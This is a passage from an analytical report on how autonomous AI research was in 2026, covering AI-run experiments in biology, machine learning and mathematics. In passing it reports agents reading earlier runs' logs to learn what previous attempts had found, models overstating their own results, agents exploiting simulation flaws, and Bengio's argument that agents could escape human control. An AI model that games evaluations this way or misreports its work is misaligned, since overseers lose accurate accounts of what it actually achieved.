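The fourth project tested a way of detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The result was negative because the method had a basic flaw. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. One AI reviewer gave it a strong accept, while two other AI reviewers and a human expert each gave it a borderline accept. It also passed the organisers' audit of its code.

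On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra rated the AI's share of experimental design, execution and writing at 95% or more. The project also needed a person to notice that some of its output was degenerate, and two rounds of editing with people, partly to tone down exaggerated claims. The checklist measures the AI's share of the labour, but judged by the steps that could not go ahead without a person, the project was much less autonomous than 95% implies.

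The experiment was small, with one attempt at most stages, and its models are more than a year old. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' authors judge the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

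These judges were more demanding than workshop reviewers because they had already worked on the questions and knew where the difficulties were. They may also have been harder on answers that differed from their own. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, but the comparison with Trehan and Chopra suggests that as models got better, their engineering improved before their judgement about what a good answer looks like.

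### Discovering rules in invented worlds

A model might appear to discover something it had read during training. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, tried to rule this out by inventing worlds whose laws differ from Earth's. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five such worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments.

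ARIA's system, Albert, is a loop of agents with different jobs:

1. An explorer makes the first observations.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them.
3. A director chooses what to test next, or decides that the theory is complete.
4. A technician runs the chosen experiment.
5. When the logs become too long, a chronicler compresses them into a knowledge base.

People supplied the worlds and instruments and told Albert to find the rules. Albert then worked alone for up to 24 hours. GPT and Gemini models read its final theory and voted on how many rules it contained, and people checked many of the verdicts.

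With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and four of the five causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all five causal rules but only two in chemistry. Neither version found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three fields, which were ecology, physics and genetics. Albert therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 rules with GPT-5.5 and 16 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models scored much higher than those released six months earlier.

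ARIA scored models generously, running each one three times per world and keeping the best result. A system that solved a world in 40% of its attempts would solve it at least once in three attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). ARIA also didn't subtract points for incorrect rules, so Albert's score didn't fall when it mixed bad theories with good ones. A laboratory would have to spend time and materials finding out which theories were correct.

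In a separate test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, with a cost for each experiment. ARIA let some versions write their own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs. Neither ability reliably improved the results, and some versions spent a long time debugging or running elaborate optimisation programs. In early runs, agents looked for old logs to learn what previous attempts had found, so ARIA had to isolate the runs. This precaution is useful for any claim that a system discovered something independently.

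Albert comes close to level 3 on King's scale, since it chooses its own experiments within a question that people set. But its instruments return results at the speed of software and ARIA has the correct answers, advantages that biologists don't have.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The claimed discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use some of them as laboratory tools, and databases of DNA from soil, seawater and other habitats contain many that nobody has studied.

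The search went as follows:

1. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and gave the agents five examples, as Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports. They also told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes beside the enzymes, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*.
2. The agents searched 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins. In total, 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention, as Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports.
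3. They collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these down to about 20.
4. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes, found in large viruses that infect bacteria. The second agent read the sequence as plain text and noticed that a short stretch kept repeating. The instructions had not mentioned repeats.
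5. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The array is the row of repeats, and a gene for a protein of unknown function also lies next to the enzyme's gene. In their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that ordinary search programs would miss such features because they look only for what people specify in advance.

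Researchers had already described the enzyme in 2021, when they published the genome of a virus from pig farms, and had proposed that an RNA molecule was associated with it. The new observations were the repeats and the partner gene.

RNA data published in 2022 from an infection with one of these viruses showed that the repeats give rise to many small RNA molecules. Human scientists at Anthropic then tested the finding in the laboratory by putting the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, and found similar molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. The system also lacks the *cas* genes that produce the cutting proteins in CRISPR, so it may resemble CRISPR in little more than its repeats.

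Anthropic published the preprint before independent reviewers had assessed it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read a draft and called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. Outside scientists were more reserved. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota described the results as very interesting but preliminary, since they demonstrate neither gene editing nor a mechanism.

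The result may also have depended on how the agent happened to read the data. Anthropic gave seven of its models the same DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of the attempts with files, the model never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. A scientist might therefore have improved the agents' chances in very little time by telling them to look at the raw sequence.

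In the same week, another team, which included Stanford researchers, described comparable arrays beside a different family of enzymes. The team had found them with a different kind of AI, a model trained only on DNA, so autonomous agents may not be necessary for discoveries of this type.

### The Copenhagen group's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he came across the same enzymes in 2022. He and his colleagues called them "jumbotrons" and had studied them for four years without publishing. He says they had known about the repeats for over a year. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, confirmed to Zimmer that he and others in the field knew about Mestre's work.

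Mestre and his colleagues had regularly used Claude for the last three of those years. He showed it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also analysed the 2022 infection data that Anthropic relied on and had shared the unpublished analysis with Claude. Zimmer reports that *The New York Times* reviewed messages, figures and other records, which seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

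In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says he has no proof that Claude drew on his files. He considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the enzymes and steered the agents towards them with preselected data. Either explanation would make the discovery less autonomous than Anthropic claimed, because the agents would have been reproducing an answer from their training or people would have made the decisive choice at the start.

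Zimmer notes that Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. Publishing them, along with complete records of the agents' sessions, would help settle whether anyone steered the search, but not what was in the training data. A company can reduce that second uncertainty by testing its agents on data that nobody has shared with any AI system, or on an invented world like ARIA's.

The dispute weakens the claim that the finding was new more than the claim that the agents are capable. If the agents worked independently, they took a day to find a pattern that specialists had separately judged worth years of study. In that case, Mestre's work is evidence that the pattern is real.

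Anthropic says a search like this would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Suppose it takes two months and, as in Mestre's case, the group works on the enzymes for four years. Completing the search instantly would shorten the project from 48 months to 46, a duration speedup of 1.04. This calculation is rough, because Mestre also did other work during those years. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that a biologist made a similar point in a widely shared post, which the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed. The biologist wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does, which took about 20 years for CRISPR.

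### Protein design and laboratory work

Anthropic has also published a project with a clearer test of success, in which Claude's task was to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and could become drugs or laboratory tools. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, put the working knowledge of a design campaign into a single prompt. The prompt did not tell Claude which part of the target the binder should attach to, what basic shape it should have or which amino acids to use.

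In the project described in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, people chose 15 targets, most of them common benchmarks in protein design. Claude ran the design software and selected the candidates, and two outside laboratories tested them. More than 20% of the designs attached to their targets, although the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Anthropic, which develops Claude, expects better results if expert designers guide Claude and comment on intermediate results, which is some evidence that a supervised agent would outperform an autonomous one here. The results had not been peer reviewed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

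The Next Web also describes a chemical analysis that Claude completed in 25 minutes. The laboratory's finished report on the same sample arrived four days after the first measurement, which makes Claude about 230 times as fast. But a chemist needs only about 30 to 60 minutes of work per sample, so Claude was at most 2.4 times as fast in working time. Almost all of the difference was time the sample spent waiting for people, which is the kind of delay that autonomy removes.

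Robots can take over some of the physical work too. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory. An OpenAI model designed experiments, Ginkgo's machines ran them, and the model used the results to design the next ones. Technicians still work in the laboratory. This approach suits experiments that use standard equipment and can run in large batches, but it would help less with an animal study.

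### How AI companies measure their own research

Case reports cover single projects, and companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have also measured how much of their everyday AI research their systems carry out.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise Claude in this category, which Anthropic labels AL4. AL4 is different from King's level 4.

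Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and acknowledged this. A model might give Claude too much credit for work in which a person made the important decision. Trehan and Chopra saw a related bias in older models, which routinely overstated their own results. Using the same method every month would reduce the bias's effect on the trend if the rating model stayed the same. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for a small bias to explain, but the exact level is uncertain.

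The index also can't be converted directly into a speedup. If it measured researchers' time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). That is less than the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores that METR measured at Anthropic. If both figures are roughly right, much of the gain probably came from work that people still led.

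At OpenAI, people intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure covers only successful tasks, so agents must have completed an even smaller share of all such tasks without help. For example, if agents succeeded at 70% of them, they completed fewer than 35% alone.

Frequent interventions don't necessarily require much human work. A five-minute correction during a six-hour task takes only about 1% of the original working time, so a researcher could supervise many such tasks. The delay may matter more, since an agent that needs an answer at midnight might wait until morning. But if agents had a 50% chance of finishing each task without help, a project of ten independent tasks would have only about a 0.1% chance of needing no intervention. OpenAI's figures are therefore consistent with a large gain in throughput but not yet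 with autonomous research projects.

OpenAI measured its own systems as well, and neither company's figures show how much worse the results would have been if people hadn't intervened.

### Where people still come in

The table compares who made the main decisions in each case.

| Case | Choosing the question | Judging the result | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People set the topic and picked 3 of 40 ideas | Workshop reviewers | None |
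| Trehan and Chopra | People chose the fields, the source papers and the final four ideas | People ended most failed runs; three AI reviewers and one person judged the finished paper | None |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors | The original authors | None |
| ARIA | People set the task; Albert chose the hypotheses | AI models counted the rules and people checked many counts | Simulated |
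| Anthropic's enzyme search | People chose the enzyme family; the agents chose the leads | Agents made the shortlist; people tested the finding | People |
| Anthropic's protein design | People chose the targets | Laboratory measurements | Outside laboratories |

In all six cases, people set the broad question, which Level 3 systems already allow for. Setting it takes little time, since a scientist can choose an enzyme family in an afternoon and the agents can then work for a day or a month. Choosing among the ideas a system generates is more of a limit, because the work grows with the number of ideas. If a scientist needs an hour to assess each one, 40 ideas take a week and 4,000 take about two years.

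A more serious gap is that agents in the machine-learning projects could do the work but could not reliably tell whether it had succeeded or was worth doing. They did better where a measurement defined success, as in protein design. AI companies may widen this difference. The Economist reports that they increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as mathematical proofs, and that some researchers worry models will become superhuman at those problems while making obvious mistakes elsewhere. Others expect the skills to carry over. In preliminary work, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on protein folding also became better at general reasoning.

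Physical work limits biology however good the agents' judgement becomes. Independent en Español's *Anthropic afirma que Claude encontró algo potencialmente transformador en nuestros cuerpos* reports Amodei as saying that Claude may eventually operate laboratory equipment by itself, with suitable safeguards, but that Anthropic isn't doing this today. The enzyme search produced about 20 candidates in less than a day. If a laboratory investigated them one at a time and each took a year, it would be busy for about 20 years. More autonomous agents would lengthen the queue unless they could also run the experiments, or predict well enough which candidates to skip.

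## Research mathematics

Mathematics doesn't require laboratories, so an AI agent can work on a proof without waiting a year for cell experiments. A company can run thousands of copies of the agent on one problem, and a computer can check the finished proof if the agent writes it in a suitable programming language. Mathematics therefore lacks most of the limits on autonomous research in biology, which makes it the cleanest test of what autonomy adds. It is also where AI had arguably its most impressive scientific results of 2026, including a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

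### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these results rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof in small logical steps. A short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any does not. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared Lean library of definitions and theorems. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

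Mechanical checking matters because AI models can produce many more wrong proofs than right ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on translating proofs into Lean, cites a Google DeepMind project that graded 200 AI solutions to problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 13 (6.5%) were meaningfully correct, and someone had to read all 200 to find them. If the AI writes its solutions in Lean, the computer rejects the wrong ones.

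Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgot to write "greater than 2", an AI could disprove the statement by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Lean would accept the disproof. An AI could also redefine "prime" to make the conjecture trivially true. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, prevents this by comparing the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy. People still have to check the trusted copy, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

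Until very recently, writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean was extremely tedious, as Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI now does much of the work, although the proofs can be enormous. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

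### Mathematicians who direct the AI

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's interactive workbench, where agents suggest ideas, search the literature, run computations and prove theorems while the mathematician stays in charge. This is level 2 on King's scale. In early tests, the system helped researchers solve open problems, choose new directions and find papers they had overlooked. It also scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, which was a record in May 2026. Neither result shows how much faster the mathematicians worked.

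Other mathematicians have directed agents to formalise results in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a project in which one mathematician guided an AI for ten days to formalise a result in mathematical physics, and another in which two experts worked with an agent on a known theorem.

The most important result from this way of working is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".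 Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. It took the Lean community about a day to check it, as Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

1. The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.
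2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The hypothesis is therefore almost certainly true, although nobody can yet fully explain why.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a similar experience earlier in the year with a problem about fluid flow. Lean confirmed their AI-assisted proof, but the models' explanation in English was barely readable, Buckmaster told Scientific American. The two mathematicians worked through the argument step by step and wrote a version that other researchers could follow.

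### Autonomous attempts on Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 of Erdős's problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Many have become tests for AI. In January 2026, number 728 became the first that, by general agreement, an AI system had solved autonomously. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains how Kevin Barreto got an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. People then searched for earlier solutions and found none, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the AI had worked autonomously. Another person used Aristotle to simplify the proof, which still needed a write-up in ordinary mathematical language.

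A Google DeepMind agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to an open library had already written in Lean, and resolved nine (2.5%). Two had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). But Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to only seven problems. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven problems. Bloom's website also lists a fifth as solved, although the answer depends on how one reads the question. The other two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

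The number of years a problem has been open doesn't measure how much time the AI saved. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture.

Tao has criticised announcements of AI results for reporting successes without failures, and for often leaving out the costs, the human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath Erdős to fix most of these problems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, choosing ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, without human guidance, and could use at most $300 of computing and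 72 hours. It had to submit a proof or disproof that Comparator accepted.

Four of the five models solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and Epoch then ran it many more times with larger budgets and different settings. The costs in the last column include failed attempts.

| Astra's attempts | Conjectures solved | Computing cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
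| One attempt each, up to $300 and 72 hours | 2 | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| Additional attempts | 3 more | About $200,000 | About $67,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | Over $220,000 | About $44,000 |

Failed attempts account for most of the cost, since the successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384. Astra solved the two conjectures from the main run in all ten attempts, and the other three in four attempts out of ten. It solved none of the remaining conjectures in 172 attempts. Repetition therefore helped only with problems at the edge of the model's ability. Even so, $44,000 is less than an American postdoctoral researcher earns in a year, and few postdocs could expect to solve a problem of this standard in that time.

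Using a better model helped more than making more attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. The scores may understate what AI can do, because a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts

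In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. The company put the cost at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Epoch's figures show how much the number of failed attempts can matter. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

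In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the accepted answers to the official problem.

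OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes several decisions that people made during the run:

- Staff chose the prize problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents.
- About 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
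- Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI estimated the run's cost at millions of dollars. The system was at about level 3, since it worked on a question that people had set. People made only a few decisions, but these were important, and credit is hard to assign. The summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes the result to mathematicians at OpenAI, while the company says an internal system produced the proof.

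The rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the fluid problem without viscosity. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to versions with an outside force after hearing about their work. If so, people may have supplied an important hint. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, although it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

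Lean accepted the Navier–Stokes proof, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the 166-page paper. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem and the paper contains a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but mathematicians who read the paper are not studying the argument Lean checked. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force. That proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

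On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If each group answers one problem, the model had some success on about 9% of the problems.

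OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error in one also affected the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, but a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

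Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another prize problem. On November 10, a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

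### Who chose the problems and who understood the proofs

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who judged its interest | Who understood the proof | Status of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | The mathematicians using it | The same mathematicians | Presumably the same mathematicians | Left to its users |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge | Generations of mathematicians | Nobody fully, including Alpöge | Lean community confirmed the proof and the statement |
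| Erdős problem 728 | People working through Bloom's list | Erdős, who posed it | People who wrote it up from the Lean code | Lean accepted it; no earlier solution found by January |
| Google DeepMind's nine statements | Contributors who had written them in Lean | Nobody selected them for interest | Mathematicians worked out afterwards what the proofs settled | Lean accepted all nine; four problems clearly resolved |
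| FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch's five solutions | Bloom | Bloom | Mathematicians had yet to study them in September | Comparator accepted all five |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI staff | The Clay Institute | Mathematicians still working through it | Lean accepted the code, but the paper differs |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Mostly left to readers | Varies; many have had no close reading | Three withdrawn, 14 revised, about half not fully verified at release |
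| Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | The Clay Institute | Not fully, even by the committee | Committee satisfied with the Lean version |

No AI system in the table chose its own problem from mathematics as a whole. The autonomous systems were at level 3 at most, but they could still do a great deal because mathematicians had already written down thousands of precise problems. Biology has fewer precisely stated problems.

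### More theorems and more to understand

Autonomy clearly increased the number of problems that one organisation could attempt. If a mathematician spent one working day directing agents on each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the work would take about 16 years. With one prompt per problem, a few people can attempt all of them in weeks. But 100 mathematicians with the same model could do the 4,000 days of work in about two months. Autonomy therefore saved a large amount of labour, but people directing the same AI might have reached the same results.

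Results on the hardest problems are better evidence of AI's capability than of its autonomy. Alpöge steered the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff redirected the Navier–Stokes agents several times. OpenAI started its agents on all the open prize problems in September, but its October release contained no solutions to the five that remained, including the Riemann Hypothesis. This is weak evidence that human direction helped, because OpenAI soon moved agents away from the other problems and Alpöge used a different company's model. Nobody knows how many other mathematicians directed AI at famous problems and failed.

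The alternative view is that autonomy only moves the limit to people, who must still check and understand the results and choose the next problems. Without Lean, checking is a severe limit. In First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, 30 experts reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three reviewers for each. Two reviews for each of the 722 manuscripts would make 1,444 reviews. At six hours per review, the usual time in biomedicine, they would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. Proofs probably take longer to review. The AI needed roughly 2,200 hours of computing to produce the manuscripts, and much of that could run in parallel.

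AI systems that write proofs in Lean remove most of the work of checking proofs. Checking is likely to become less of a limit as these systems get better at formalisation, and people will mainly have to check the statements. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by waiting until it had a Lean version of every result.

Lean doesn't help people understand a proof. A mathematician who needed a month to understand each of the 372 groups of results would take 31 years. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford said they had wanted to know why it is true. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge and said that work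 on the hypothesis could now begin. At a Royal Society meeting in October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

Progress doesn't always have to wait for understanding, however. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann Hypothesis holds, and those theorems now stand without the assumption. OpenAI's agents used the solution for fluids without viscosity within days, before outside mathematicians had seen it. Autonomy therefore multiplies output if that means verified theorems, because AI systems can build on one another's results without waiting for people. But human attention limits how fast output grows if it means mathematics that people understand and can use to form new ideas.

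Choosing problems has not limited AI yet, since 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open in late October. But few people care about many of the conjectures that exist. An automated pipeline has translated 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences into Lean, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider their significance uncertain. Agents with more autonomy could settle many such conjectures without advancing the field much. Until AI can judge which problems matter, mathematicians will have to keep supplying good ones, which is less work than proving theorems but requires experience.

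### Fields without cheap validation

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that fields whose results a computer can verify will advance fastest. As AI brings the cost of a new idea close to zero, the cost of testing ideas becomes the limit, and without large investments in laboratories that cost will remain high. A simple formula shows the effect:

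cost per confirmed result = (cost of an attempt + cost of testing it) / share of attempts that succeed

Epoch set a limit of $300 per attempt and had a success rate of 2 in 68. The laboratory example assumes the same success rate but a $10,000 experiment for each idea.

| Case | AI cost per attempt | Test | Cost per confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Lean | $300 | Almost free | $10,200 |
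| Mathematics, AI ten times cheaper | $30 | Almost free | $1,020 |
| Laboratory science | $300 | $10,000 | $350,200 |
| Laboratory science, AI ten times cheaper | $30 | $10,000 | $341,020 |

Making AI ten times cheaper cuts the cost by 90% in mathematics but by less than 3% in the laboratory. Doubling the success rate halves the cost in both. Where tests are expensive, better judgement about what to test is therefore worth much more than more copies of the AI. Autonomy could still save people's time, but their time is only part of the cost.

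Cheap copies of an AI system can help with desk work in any field, including reading, planning and analysis, as they can in mathematics. Mechanical checks also work in parts of software development and AI research, where a program can run a test or compute a score. The risk of proving the wrong statement has parallels in other fields, such as molecules that score well but make poor drugs.

In physics, Lean can check a derivation but not whether nature behaves as the equations predict. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports mixed reactions, including one physicist's complaint about problems the AI had introduced. Even a flawless derivation would need evidence from experiments, and facilities such as particle accelerators take years to build. The proof about Yang–Mills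 theory will probably not change how physicists work, according to Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem. Experiments had already given physicists good reason to trust the theory.

Biology and medicine, the subjects of Amodei's forecast, are the furthest from this kind of validation. Tomašev and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even though computational design has improved. The trend could reverse, since the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Simulations can already help scientists discard poor candidates before testing them, but the simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit their flaws.

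AI also can't create more volunteers for clinical trials. If it designs more personalised treatments, each will suit fewer patients, so researchers may need even longer to recruit enough of them.

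## The scientific benefits claimed for non-agentic Scientist AI

In biology, where each test is slow and expensive, an AI that helped scientists choose the right experiments would be valuable even if it ran none itself. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would work this way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that highly capable AI agents could escape human control, and that society can have many of AI's benefits without such agents. They expect Scientist AI to help scientists "dramatically accelerate" progress, including in healthcare, but they don't estimate the speedup in their section on scientific research.

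### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as having three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that only learns to label data accurately is not. They claim that an AI needs all three to cause the loss of control they fear. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions.

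The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates and weights theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work slightly differently. An Explainer proposes statements that might explain the data, and a Predictor supplies all the probabilities, including those of the Explainer's statements. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, describes this as a creative generator with a neutral estimator assessing its proposals.

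### Weighing theories about a drug target

Suppose biologists find that patients with scarred livers have high levels of a protein, K, and that K often rises before the scarring appears. They want to know whether blocking K would reduce the scarring. The protein and all the numbers below are hypothetical, but the method is the one Bengio and colleagues propose. The weight of each theory is proportional to

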